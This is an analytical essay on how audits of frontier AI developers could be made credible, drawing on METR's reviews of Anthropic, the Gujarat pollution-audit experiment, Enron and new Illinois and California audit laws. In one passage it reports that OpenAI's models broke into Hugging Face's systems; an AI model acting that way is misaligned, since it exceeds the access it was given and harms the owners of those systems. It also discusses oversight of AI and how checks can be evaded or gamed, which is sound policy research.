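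Financial auditing also improved after a failure. In 1938 investigators found that about a fifth of the assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Much of what was missing was stock supposedly held in warehouses. The company's auditors had followed the normal practice of the time, which did not require them to inspect the stock in person. In 1939 the American accountants' professional body made observing the stock count a standard procedure.

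The profession could learn from that scandal because somebody found the fraud and a body with authority then changed the procedure. In New York, university researchers, civil-liberties advocates and the State Comptroller found the faults, but the department responsible for the law declined to pursue many of them. Failures are also harder to find in frontier AI, where catastrophes are too rare to expose a bad audit. Regulators could get some of the same feedback by hiding a fault in a model and seeing which auditors find it.

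Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current efforts to write audit standards can do active harm. They say that internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and that external audits need credible standards, which the industry cannot supply by writing its own. They propose a permanent board to develop auditing methods and update them as AI changes. Farley and Lansang (2025), drawing on financial auditing, similarly call for mandatory audits by professionals who follow established standards under government oversight.

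A board could have settled the confusion over impact ratios above 1 by issuing a short notice, and could have banned randomly generated scores. But it could not have made employers publish their audits or stopped them from deciding that the law did not apply, because those problems came from the law and its enforcement. A board also takes time to set up and has to find experts on frontier models who do not depend on the developers. Illinois will require its first audits from January 2028, whether or not such a board exists by then.

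There is good reason to start auditing early, provided that companies cannot present experimental audits as proof of safety. Legislators could require every public reference to an audit to state what was audited, the criteria, the date and the level of assurance, and treat any claim that goes beyond the audit as a misleading statement. They could adopt this rule before auditors agree on how to test a frontier model.

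## What auditors may see and publish

An audit statement is only as good as the evidence behind it, and AI companies largely decide what evidence an auditor gets. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These contracts can keep auditors from finding problems or disclosing the ones they find.

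### Four kinds of access

Anyone can query the public product. Their queries show how the system responds to customers, but not what the model could do without its filters or what the company's staff use internally.

An auditor with access to the model itself can test it without filters, read its reasoning, examine its internal calculations, or train it a little further to bring out hidden abilities. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. But a model's internals don't show how well the company guards it against theft, or whether managers ignored an earlier warning. The auditor also needs proof that customers get the same model it tested.

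Auditors can learn some of what they need from documents and interviews. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written in February and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence and said that the report itself did not establish this. Interviews can also bring out explanations that no document contains. However, the company usually selects the documents, and staff may be careful about what they tell an outsider.

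An evaluator who works inside the company for months can watch a model during training and follow decisions as managers make them. An evaluator who visits once a year has to reconstruct both from records, which may not exist. But a few evaluators can't watch a whole company, and working there doesn't give them the right to publish anything. They may also come to share the outlook of the people they work with.

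### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. In January 2026, they placed the best existing evaluations at this level and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI in general.

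At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. The audit also covers risks across the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models. The paper urges the leading developers to reach this level soon. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor relies even less on trust, and at AAL-4 it can rule out deception by the company about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet.

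A simple example shows why deception is hard to rule out. Suppose a company has run 40 internal tests and five went badly. If the company picks the ten test records that the auditor reads, the auditor may see none of the five. If the auditor picks ten at random from a complete list, the probability of seeing at least one is

1 − C(35, 10) / C(40, 10) ≈ 0.78,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* records from *n*. The auditor then has to know that the list is complete, which requires something like an automatic log that the company cannot edit.

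To keep findings current, Brundage and colleagues would let them lapse when the conditions behind them change, and would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a release or serious incident and continuous automated monitoring of the live service. (Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models, METR among them, and such organisations would get more work if companies adopted it.)

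### What METR saw at Anthropic

In its assessment of 5 November 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment is the most informative example so far of what an evaluator with deep access can learn and publish. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

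*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received from Anthropic, which includes measurements from each stage of training, the compute spent in each domain, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

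The assessment went beyond AAL-1 in some ways, since METR saw a lot of confidential data and studied the company rather than one product. It fell short of a full AAL-2 audit because it covered a single question and relied on Anthropic's own measurements.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Benchmark scores alone gave 1.9 times in the main analysis, and between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other reasonable assumptions. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Benchmarks can't measure AI's share, and interviewees gave different explanations. One researcher said AI let people try many ideas they would once have skipped, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

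### What readers never saw

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it used that right to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR reported that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

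These gaps matter because the published benchmarks are consistent with both almost no acceleration and a nearly threefold acceleration. METR's estimate of about a twofold acceleration rested partly on evidence that readers cannot see. Mowshowitz says the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. He takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot tell which description is fairer.

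METR's freedom to state its conclusions was still useful. Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic's own analysis justified, and readers would not have known this without METR.

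METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, also disagreed with the company on substance. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Earlier reviews had different terms, and the company's formal powers were a poor guide to how much it removed. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication, but it redacted nothing. Redactions also removed little of importance from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the product of the four-company pilot. Lucas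 Sato wrote that the redactions to METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, which included long extracts from the model's reasoning, did not affect the conclusions.

| Review | What the company could do | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, without editorial control | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says so |
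| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The most likely explanation is the subject matter. A review of a finished argument contains few secrets, but competitors could use an account of why a company's research has sped up to speed up their own. If so, redaction rights will do the most damage in audits of research acceleration, where outsiders have the least evidence of their own.

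### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to placing independent evaluators inside it. Its first announced partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators could verify whether it keeps its safety commitments, find blind spots and report incidents. It acknowledged that there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

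The plan had begun to operate by mid-October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, an organisation concerned with biological risks, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

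The November assessment began before this announcement, so it is not a clean test of the new arrangement. It does suggest that working on site helps evaluators see evidence much more than it helps them publish it. The arrangement is also voluntary, so a company can accept one evaluator and refuse another. That same September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

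### What Illinois will require

From 2028, Illinois will replace some of this discretion with law. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the yearly audit must examine whether a large developer has complied with the act's framework requirements. The auditor's signed report must describe any material deviations, the company's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

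The developer must also send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but they too receive the redacted version. The developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. Officials could presumably demand the full version in an investigation, but they would first need a reason to open one, and that reason might be in the redacted part.

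Illinois guarantees a public report every year, which no voluntary arrangement does. But METR's contract with Anthropic arguably handled redactions better for readers. MoFo's list of the contents of an Illinois audit report does not include a statement of whether the auditor's conclusions depend on what the company removed. The law does make developers describe and justify their redactions in the separate reports that accompany new models, which is helpful, but that explanation comes from the company that wants the secrecy.

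### Testing the case for secrecy

Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The concern about competitors is partly about safety, because a published audit that showed every developer how to double the speed of its research would increase the danger the audit was meant to measure.

Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report while giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. This addresses the concern about competitors as long as regulators keep the full report confidential. Illinois already requires developers to send a state agency confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. They could submit the full audit report the same way.

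A dispute in Britain shows what can happen when no law requires such disclosure. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full version. She called the missing information highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish the report did not justify keeping it from a committee, and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. His reasoning is sound, but Anthropic could fairly ask how a parliamentary committee would store the document and who would interpret it. A specialist regulator could answer those questions more easily.

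Sharing sensitive material with auditors also creates a security risk, because each organisation that holds a copy is another target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

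A secure reading room reduces the risk of leaks. A few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents at the company, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and take no copies away. Regulators could use the same room. Because the documents stay at the company, security is a weak reason to deny vetted auditors or officials access. But a reading room lets only a handful more people see the documents, and readers of the published report still cannot see them.

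Readers of a redacted report depend on the auditor's right to say that the company withheld something important. METR used this right, and without it the November assessment would have seemed much better supported than it was. The right would be more useful if the auditor had to list each redaction with its general subject, the company's reason, and whether the conclusion would stand without the missing evidence. Someone other than the company should settle disputes over redactions, as judges have long done by inspecting a contested document in private before deciding whether a party may withhold it. Redactions could also expire, perhaps after a year or two, since most research secrets lose their value to competitors as methods change.

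None of these measures fully answers an objection in Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can keep a client's ledgers confidential because readers know the accounting rules the auditor applied. Readers of an AI audit have no such rules, and other researchers can't find the flaws in a method whose inputs they never see.

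Her argument is strongest for evidence about how dangerous a model is, because that evidence often reveals little about how to build one. A law could therefore bar companies from redacting, at a minimum, which of their own thresholds a model has crossed, the test results that decided this, and any point on which the auditor disagreed with the company. Evidence about research speed would remain difficult to publish, because the number that measures the danger can also be a trade secret.

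## Who selects, pays and supervises the auditors

In most industries, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, so even an auditor with full access may write the report the client wants. The best evidence of how this arrangement affects audits, and how to fix it, comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to undergo a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a false report could end an auditor's career. Even so, auditors and plants told researchers that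 a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

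- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These *back-checks* were unannounced.
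- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers also ran back-checks on some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that dust from boiler chimneys was within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, and between three-quarters of the limit and the limit at 73%. The back-checks found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Auditors had apparently made up passing figures that were ordinary enough not to attract attention.

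Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the dust readings were still in the suspicious band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

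The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate this estimate, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Truthful audits changed what plants did only where the plants expected the regulator to act, and the worst polluters had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where the plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under half the limit.

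The new system did not significantly change the share of plants that avoided audits altogether. Across the groups, around 30% submitted no report in a given year.

### Why the four changes belong together

Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test them separately. The bonus may have led auditors to report more of the pollution they found. Reported pollution in the plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the bonus started for everyone in that group at once, so some other change at the same time could explain the jump.

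Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the changes would do little alone, and an invented example shows why. Suppose an auditor has five clients, earns a profit of $1 million a year from each and expects to keep them for ten years. A candid report that loses one client costs the auditor $10 million. Suppose also that there is a one in five chance of a back-check, that a back-check exposes a false report half the time, and that exposure ends the whole business, worth $50 million. The expected cost of a false report is then

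0.2 × 0.5 × $50 million = $5 million,

so the auditor does better to lie. If the state assigns and pays the auditor, candour no longer costs anything, and the same back-checks are enough to deter lying unless the client offers a bribe of more than $5 million. Assignment without back-checks would leave the auditor free to take the fee and invent the readings.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with auditors if it had gone on longer. Measuring a chimney's emissions again is also much easier than repeating a judgment about whether an AI company followed its safety framework. But the behaviour of the firms that worked under both systems is probably not peculiar to Gujarat, because similar things have happened in richer countries and other trades.

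### Bond ratings and vehicle tests

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead. The two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, switched at different times. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Moody's charged borrowers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings on average. After Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, the difference disappeared.

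The higher ratings may still have been accurate, since Standard & Poor's might have been too strict before. But its ratings rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, where it had the most to gain from rating generously. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar finding from a study that compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

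Competition between inspectors can make the problem worse. New York State lets private garages test cars' emissions, and drivers choose the garage. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state restricted the price of a test, so garages had few ways to attract customers other than leniency. *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (2008), by Pierce and Snyder, found that inspectors who moved between garages quickly adjusted their pass rates to match those of each garage.

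A large, competitive market of AI auditors would therefore not by itself produce honest audits. If the developer chooses its own auditor, each new auditor gives it another chance to find a lenient one. More auditors are useful if somebody else makes the choice.

### Enron's auditor

Concern for its reputation does not always keep an audit firm honest, although large firms have long argued that it does, on the grounds that no single client is worth the loss of all the others. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, together less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen nevertheless approved accounts that hid Enron's debts in partnerships, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

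Andersen as a whole had little to gain from Enron, but the Houston partners who handled the account had a great deal to gain. Andersen had also advised on the transactions it audited. The Powers report (2002), an inquiry commissioned by Enron's board, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of the partnerships involved alone. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

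Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires a committee of independent directors, instead of the executives, to hire and pay a listed company's auditor. The auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge of the audit must hand over to another partner after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can discipline them. The board inspects the largest firms every year and gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies.

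Companies still hire their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. They reported that three former chairmen of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of requiring companies to rotate audit firms, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

Inspection seems to help even when the client still chooses its auditor. Some foreign governments refused to admit the board's inspectors, although auditors there worked for companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors who were open to inspection. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

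Auditors can game inspections too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. One source was a former board employee whom KPMG had hired. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. The firm admitted the facts in 2019 and paid a $50 million penalty. Inspections work only if auditors cannot learn in advance which audits will be checked, and the prospect of a well-paid job at an audit firm can lead a regulator's staff to tell them.

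### The Illinois audit duty

Yearly audits in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer may not make payment conditional on the result. The auditor must also show competence, including experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models.

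These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, such as an audit firm owning shares in the developer or earning a bonus for a clean report. But the developer still picks the auditor, pays the fee and can pick a different auditor next year. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to give the result the client would prefer, even if the contract doesn't reward it. The ordinary auditors in Gujarat could have met both independence rules.

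The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the Senate's version from May, has several other gaps. It does not define a financial interest, so a firm that earned ten times its audit fee by consulting for the same developer might argue that the developer was only a customer, as Enron was for Andersen. The clause also gives the state no say in the choice of auditor, sets no limit on how many years an auditor can stay, and makes no provision for anyone to repeat any of the work.

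The clause also does not address a developer that dismisses its auditor shortly before an unfavourable report. Listed companies in the United States must announce a change of auditor within days and describe any recent disagreements with the former auditor. Illinois could copy that rule at almost no cost, and it would make it easier to see when a developer is shopping for a lenient auditor.

### California's two laws

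California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). One of them, SB 813, creates *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising them and the procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to use these organizations (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

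The bill's rule on verifier independence changed in an important way shortly before it passed. Every version before the last, as reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), barred a verifier from having "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. The final version bans only operational and management dependence. It lets the company pay the verifier at "reasonable market rates", provided the payment does not depend on the result, and the agency must consider whether a verifier keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) dates the last amendment to 26 August, four days before the final votes.

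The old wording was impractical because a verifier funded by fees from the companies it assesses depends on them financially, and the bill provided no other funding. Legislators could have solved this by creating a common fund, but they relaxed the rule instead.

The final text also changed how an audit counts in a lawsuit over harm. A 2025 version would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This gives developers less reason to hire a verifier, but also less reason to prefer a lenient one.

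The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell audits of compliance with state law (text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor may not examine its own work, a rule Andersen would have broken by auditing work on which it had advised Enron. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit. The report must list any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of many of these.

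The final law bars an individual auditor from seeking or accepting a job with the developer during the audit. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Without that restriction, an auditor could join the developer within days of signing the report. AI companies pay far more than most organisations that evaluate them, so the hope of a job offer may influence a junior auditor more than the fee their employer receives for the audit.

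The law lets the agency investigate an auditor after somebody reports misconduct, but it does not provide for routine inspections. New York City's department relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law and found almost nothing. An auditor's client is best placed to notice a careless audit but has no reason to complain about one that went in its favour. The agency can write further rules, which could add inspections, but it would need money and staff to carry them out.

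### The federal draft

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislators, summarises the draft's audit provisions. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verifiers, set rules on conflicts of interest, receive the verifiers' audit results and withdraw licences from those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year to assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate and whether they followed them.

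Under this draft, as in Illinois, the developer would choose the verifier. But to keep its licence, the verifier would have to satisfy an office that had read every verifier's reports. If one verifier found no problems at ten developers and another found problems at most of them, the office could ask why.

A discussion draft invites comments and has no legal force. When Newsom signed the California laws in September, he was still calling on the federal government to pass national rules.

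### Who pays for evaluations now

Much of the current evidence about frontier models comes from nonprofits that accept no fees from developers but still need their help. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, one such nonprofit, METR, investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI supplied for free. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as those involved in the attack.

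Free access creates a weaker conflict of interest than a fee. METR cannot pay salaries with it, and OpenAI cannot take back what METR has already used. But an evaluator that will need the same help for its next inquiry has a reason not to offend the company. A model may also be poor at evaluating a closely related model, because the two could share blind spots. If METR had refused the offer, it would have had to raise $400,000 for a single inquiry or do a smaller one.

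Legislators could remove this dependence by requiring developers to give approved evaluators a fixed amount of access, on terms that developers cannot change after a critical report. Anthropic's broader policy proposal of June 2026, which the committee's analysis quotes, recommends government money or "pooled funding" so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. It also recommends exploring a licensing system. Neither Illinois nor California adopted pooled funding.

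### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What can still go wrong | Use in AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer cannot reward leniency with the next contract | Bribes, or a job offer later | None |
| Pooled funding | The auditor's fee does not come from the client | Auditors still compete to please if the developer chooses | Proposed by Anthropic |
| Rotation | No auditor stays long enough to grow close to the client | The next auditor also wants to be hired, and has to start learning again | None in the Illinois audit clause |
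| Licensing | The state can exclude bad auditors | The state has to find out which ones are bad | Register and voluntary recognition in California; compulsory in the federal draft |
| Back-checks | A second measurement exposes false reports | The auditor learns which work will be checked | None |

Rotation and licensing are the easiest remedies to adopt, because companies can still choose their own auditors. Gujarat's old system had both, and auditors still misreported more than a quarter of readings. Without back-checks, the regulator had little evidence to justify withdrawing an auditor's certificate, and rotation only replaced one auditor eager to please the plant with another.

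Back-checks are harder to organise in AI than in a factory. A second team can repeat a test only if the developer has kept the same version of the model, filters and instructions. Other findings are judgments, such as whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its framework. The second team can review the same files without seeing the first team's conclusion, but competent auditors may disagree in good faith.

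For such judgments, a regulator could plant a problem for the auditor to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman (2012) on contracts in which an employer secretly changes the conditions to see whether the monitor reports the change. An AI regulator might have a fictitious failed test placed in a developer's records, or give the auditor a model with a hidden fault. Somebody at the developer would probably have to know about the false record and might warn the auditor, so supplying a faulty model is safer. A planted fault also tests only whether auditors find faults like it.

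In a workable system, a public body would draw each developer's auditor at random from a licensed pool, pay the auditor from a levy on developers, and have a different organisation repeat perhaps a fifth of the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and this surely applies to frontier AI. The public body would itself become a target for influence, but random selection would leave it less discretion.

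### Objections to independent selection

In opposing an early version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". That description is close to the truth. The shortage of auditors is a good reason to begin with a few developers and to delay audits that nobody can yet perform well, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose their own auditors, because picking the most lenient one does as much damage when there are few auditors as when there are many.

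The fee in Gujarat attracted more auditors than the experiment could use, so dependable pay may help create a profession of AI auditors. Until then, the draw would have to account for expertise, because a team that specializes in biological weapons may be unable to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system. If only one team is qualified, the state can appoint it directly and ask a university or government institute to do the back-checks.

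Duflo and colleagues estimate that their reform cost an extra $1,300 or so per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call the estimate tentative. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. If a frontier audit cost $5 million a year and repeating a fifth of it cost another $1 million, the total would be $6 million. That is 1.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the state laws' $500 million threshold, and 0.06% for one with $10 billion. A levy proportional to revenue would spread the burden more evenly.

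The cost of supervision could be a bigger problem for auditors than for developers. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an early version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If the estimate still holds and 50 auditors register, full recovery would require a fee of $100,000 to $200,000 from each, which might drive out small nonprofits. Charging developers instead would avoid this.

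An assigned auditor sees no more of a developer's trade secrets than one the developer chose, though developers also worry about exposing them. The Illinois bill lets developers restrict auditors' notes and require them to read documents on the premises, and the same protections could apply under any method of selection. Developers have more reason to fear that the draw will pick an auditor with close ties to a competitor. They should be able to object to a particular auditor for a stated reason, and the public body should decide whether the reason is good.

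A developer should not be able to refuse an auditor without giving a reason. Suppose its auditor is drawn at random from a pool of six, one of whom is lenient, and the developer knows which one. It has a one in six chance of getting the lenient auditor. If it can freely refuse one auditor and have another drawn from the rest, the chance rises to one in three, and with two refusals it rises to one in two.

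Fragmented standards are a harder problem. Illinois expects audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist yet for the safety of frontier models. California will write its own criteria for verifiers, and a federal office might write others. Developers could face repeated audits of the same practices, or look for the state with the easiest standard to meet.

Both states have tried to limit the duplication. SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing audits where they meet its requirements. The Illinois bill lets a developer comply by meeting a federal law the state has designated, if that law requires audits at least roughly as strict. Sharing audits saves money, but one lenient audit can then satisfy several governments. A state that accepts another's audit should therefore ask who chose the auditor and whether anyone checked the work, as well as which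 standard the auditor applied.

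## How regulators in other industries were captured

A public body that assigns auditors, reads their reports and imposes penalties can end up serving the companies it supervises. *Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars disagree about how industries do this, and the answer matters because a remedy for bribery, for example, does nothing about officials who sincerely share the industry's views.

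### Stigler's market for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. He treated politics as a kind of market. Governments have a power to coerce that companies lack, and an industry can profit by getting a government to use that power on its behalf. Because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share, industries with political strength usually prefer rules that keep competitors out.

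Stigler's example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost the country $5 billion or more a year. That was about $25 for each American, too little for most people to study the policy or change their vote. The oil companies had billions at stake, so they had a strong reason to lobby.

George Stigler tested his theory of regulation on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. Trucks competed best over short distances, so he expected stricter limits where rail journeys were short, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks. The data matched both predictions. These two factors and road quality explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds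 on trucks that served only one.

Stigler's theory fits safety regulation less well, because companies more often want to weaken safety rules than to use them against competitors. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* calls this weakening *corrosive capture* and says it is now probably more common than the kind Stigler described.

### Hidden information and side payments

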